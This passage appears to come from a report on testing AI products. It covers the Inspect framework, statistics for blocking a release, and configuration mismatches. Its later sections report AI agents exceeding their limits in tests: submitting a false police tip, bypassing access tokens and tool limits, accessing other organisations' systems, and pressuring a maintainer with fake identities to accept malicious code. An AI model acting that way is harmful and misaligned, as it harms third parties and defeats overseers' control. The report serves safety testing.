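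The second rate is the most useful line for someone who has to fix the problem, but a transcript alone can't provide it. The tool has to pick a part of the system prompt that might matter and rerun the test without it. An AI model could propose which parts to try, much as AutoSOUP's model proposes conditions for a harness, and the repeated runs would show which ones affect the result.

Suppressing warnings also needs more care than it does for C code. Goanna's users could hide a warning about a line of code, and that line stayed the same until somebody edited it. The vendor of an AI model can replace the model without any change to the product's own code, and a decision to hide a warning about the old model may no longer be right for the new one.

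## Safety tests in the build pipeline: Inspect and the problem of varying results

A team has to repeat its safety tests whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change. Build pipelines already rerun ordinary software tests when code changes. A team can add language model tests to these pipelines with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Petri also runs on Inspect.

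### The parts of a test

UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* introduces a test as a combination of a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. Tests of agents usually add a sandbox, and every run leaves a log. A test for an agent that might send company files to outsiders could look like this:

```
@task
def outside_disclosure():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("meetings.json"),
        solver=react(prompt=PRODUCT_PROMPT,
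                     tools=[read_file(), fake_email()]),
        scorer=no_outside_email(),
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

- The dataset is a table of inputs, here requests to summarise files for a meeting. Each row can also hold a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver produces the result. The simplest one sends the prompt to the model and collects the answer. `react` lets the model reason, call a tool, read what comes back and repeat.
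- The scorer decides whether the run passed. Many scorers use a judge model, with the errors that this brings, but here a few lines of ordinary code can check the recipient's address.
- The sandbox is a separate environment, in this case a Docker container, where the model's commands run without touching the developer's own files.
- The log holds the messages, tool calls and scores. The command `inspect view` opens it in a browser, and an extension shows it inside the editor VS Code.

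The team would have to write `read_file`, `fake_email` and `no_outside_email`. It can avoid even that by choosing a ready-made test, of which Inspect has more than 200, according to Socket's *inspect-ai*. In a build pipeline, a test of either kind would run as follows:

1. A developer changes the system prompt, and the pipeline installs a fixed version of Inspect.
2. The pipeline runs `inspect eval`, followed by the name of the test and the name of the model. An option repeats every input a chosen number of times. Inspect calls each repeat an epoch.
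3. A short script reads the log, checks that every run finished and counts the failures. In Inspect a low score is a valid result, not an error, so the team has to supply the rule that stops the build.
4. The pipeline keeps the log, and a developer who sees a red cross opens the transcripts that failed.

The check in step 3 that every run finished is easy to leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* records that truncated logs could be read as empty until a correction in late October 2026. A script that only counted failures would have found none in such a log and allowed the release.

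### A tool that changes every few days

The newest version of Inspect in mid-November 2026 was 0.3.287, which AISI had released on 31 October as its eleventh release that month. The listing for September's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) describes the software as a beta version for researchers and developers.

Some of October's changes could alter a team's results. AISI corrected two scorers that gave a perfect score if tidying the text for comparison left nothing of the right answer. Another correction restored the test author's original order of text and images, and AISI warned that baselines "may shift on rerun". One of Inspect's own tests had been unable to fail, the same fault that outsiders found in an Amazon proof. Coverity's customers were angry when an upgrade changed their results, and a team that always installs the latest Inspect may find its results changing too. The team should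 upgrade Inspect separately from any change to its product, and run the old and new versions of Inspect side by side once.

Confident AI's commercial tool is aimed more at product teams than Inspect, which leaves the team to arrange who hears about a failure. In August 2026, in a release titled "Don't Cry Wolf", Confident AI added four alert priorities, from critical down to info, so that a team's chat channel can show only the urgent alerts (Confident AI's *Product Changelogs*). But the user sets the priority when creating the alert, so a clear failure and a doubtful one arrive with the same label. C-STAT's certainty ratings have the same weakness.

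### What fifty clean runs are worth

A completed bounded check covers every permitted input. After an Inspect test passes, however, the same input may still fail on the next run, and inputs outside the dataset may fail consistently.

A model's results can vary between runs, so a team can miss a failure even after repeating a test many times. If a model fails a test with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 2% of the time therefore has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing 50 runs in a row.

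The calculation also works in reverse. After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the rate at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

| Runs without a failure | Chance of this if the model fails 2% of the time | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
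| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

A tool can easily hide the uncertainty that remains when every run passes. The usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate gives zero in that case, so a report of 50 passes out of 50 may show a margin of error of zero. A display for non-specialists should instead print the upper limit on the failure rate: "no failures in 50 runs; the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%".

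The limit applies only to inputs like those in the dataset, and repeating the same inputs is less useful than testing different ones. Suppose an agent always fails on 2% of the requests that users send and never on the others. A team that draws 30 requests at random and runs each ten times has 300 results, but it will miss the fault 55% of the time because it has tested only 30 requests. If it ran 300 different requests once each, it would miss the fault 0.2% of the time.

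Repeats do matter for the opposite kind of fault, where a model handles a request correctly on most tries. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this fault in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that people find easy. Their 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

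Part of the fall is arithmetic, because four independent tries that are each 97% likely to be correct will all be correct only 89% of the time. But a developer who tries each input once still sees the 97%, while a customer who asks the same thing every week gets results closer to the lower figure. Kelly and colleagues tested simple competence, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, so their numbers can't be applied to safety failures.

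*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats. When three pass-or-fail verdicts are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs disagree. About 14% of tests (two thirds of 21%) therefore changed their verdict between any two repeats, although nobody had changed anything. A build pipeline that reported each change as a new fault or a fix would produce about 14 false reports per 100 tests. The total scores were much steadier, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between repeats, so it is safer to block a release on the total score than on individual tests.

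### A rule for blocking a release

These figures lead to a rule that a team can write down before it looks at any results:

1. Choose the highest failure rate the product can tolerate. At a million requests a month, 1% is 10,000 failures, which may be bearable for a clumsy summary but not for a leaked file.
2. Divide 3 by that rate to get the number of runs: 300 for 1%, or 3,000 for 0.1%. Use different inputs as far as possible, drawn from what users actually send.
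3. Block the release if any run fails. If runs are missing or the scorer gave no verdict, mark the test inconclusive and block the release until somebody has looked.
4. Never repeat a failed test in the hope of a pass.

The fourth point needs some defence, because programmers often rerun an ordinary test that fails now and then. If a single failure fails the test, a model that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 50 runs. Allowing up to three attempts raises that chance to 74%. A team that reruns the test should count the failures from all attempts together.

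The rule also raises false alarms of its own. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% limit requires, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs. A team with 20 such tests would almost never release anything. It can allow a few failures if it pays for more runs. Each rule in this table gives a model that fails exactly 1% of the time a 5% chance of passing:

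| Rule | Blocks a model that fails 2% of the time | Blocks one that fails 0.5% | Blocks one that fails 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in 299 runs | 99.8% | 78% | 26% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 99.9% | 68% | 8% |
| At most 3 in 773 | over 99.9% | 54% | 0.8% |

The last rule needs about two and a half times as many runs as the first and almost eliminates false alarms for a very good model. Developers should still read every failure, including the ones the rule allows, because three leaked customer files count the same as three harmless slips.

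Running 773 agent tasks after every edit to a prompt would be slow and expensive. A team can sensibly run a small test on each change and the full one before a release, much as Goanna ran at every compilation and Microsoft's driver verifier ran before shipping. Fifty runs are enough to catch an edit that breaks something badly, since a model that now fails 10% of the time would pass all fifty only about once in 200 attempts. But fifty runs are too few to detect small changes. A team needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%.

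### Testing a different product from the one users have

These calculations apply only if the team tested the system that people use. A test that sends prompts straight to the model may leave out the system prompt, filters or search tool that users get, much as an analyser without the right compiler options checks the wrong code.

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 concerned such a mistake. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about voting, and McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where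 some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

If the reply is right, the interface explains little of Claude's result. But the testers could have predicted the objection. In early 2024, another group gathered about 50 experts to test five models on election questions, also through developer interfaces, and conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. The testers could have answered the objection in advance by putting every question to both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates.

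Developers also lose track of configurations. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that the classifiers had been missing from exchanges with its contractors for 11 months. No test of the public service could have found this, because the classifiers were working there.

Goanna's makers solved the corresponding problem by recording the real compiler calls. A product team can get close to that by sending test inputs through the same address and login that a customer's request would use. Inspect can also run agents built with other frameworks, so a team need not rebuild its agent for the test. Confident AI's August release began recording which address each model call went to, so a team can at least notice afterwards if a call went to the wrong one.

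An easy safeguard would be to start every test with a request that the product's filter is known to block. If the request gets through, the filter is off and the tool should stop with an error. Inspect added a related safeguard only recently. Since 21 October 2026, it has warned users when a test's sandbox settings have no effect.

### When a test acts on the real world

Goanna and CBMC check a program without running it, so the check cannot do any damage. Testing an agent means letting it act, so the test can affect anything the agent's tools can reach.

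On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

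Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs they occurred in, so nobody outside the company can tell how rare they are.

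The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which makes Inspect, had a worse experience. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, deliberately conducted with internet access and without the vendors' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

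The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, as intended, and no agent broke out of it, but the set-up included an internet connection. A non-specialist who reads "sandboxed" in a tool's documentation could easily assume that nothing gets out. In some runs the task description was also faulty, so the agent worked from the false premise that it could only succeed by going beyond the exercise. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

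The incident also shows that one test on the live internet can contaminate the next. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so the formula (1 − p)ⁿ no longer applies.

Telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The prompt had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but missed a set of tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case.

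A packaged tool should therefore start with the network off and with imitation tools, like the `fake_email` in the example, and make users give a reason for each real connection. AISI will likewise require internet access to be justified each time in its own tests, and is introducing monitors that can stop a run in progress. Since mid-October, Inspect's Docker sandboxes have blocked agents from writing to folders on the host machine unless the user explicitly allows it, and recent releases have added support for live monitors called sentinels. However, restrictions can make tests less realistic, and Petri's makers have worked hard to increase realism. An agent that receives an error every time it opens a web page may soon work out that it is in a test.

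### Whether new laws will create buyers for reports

Coding standards such as MISRA created demand for Goanna's reports, and two American state laws might do the same for evidence about AI models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to do so.

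The audits are the more promising source of demand. An auditor needs evidence that people outside the company can check, and a complete log with the version, the configuration and every transcript is better evidence than a score alone. The 72-hour limit may also lead developers to search their transcripts sooner. A tip marked as spam would hardly count as a critical incident, but a company that takes 81 days to find and report a minor incident might also be slow to notice a critical one.

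Still, the comparison with MISRA is weak in two respects. A program can check many of MISRA's rules line by line, but each AI developer writes its own safety framework, so a vendor cannot build one report that fits them all. There are also far fewer potential customers. IAR Systems alone had around 46,000 customers, while only a handful of AI developers meet a revenue threshold of $500 million. All of them can afford specialists, and most build their own tests.

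The engineers who most need a packaged tool work for companies that pay for access to a model and build a product on it. Neither law requires anything of those companies. MISRA spread because firms that bought software required compliance in their contracts. A bank or a hospital could likewise require its suppliers to report the number of runs, the failures and the exact configuration behind each safety claim.
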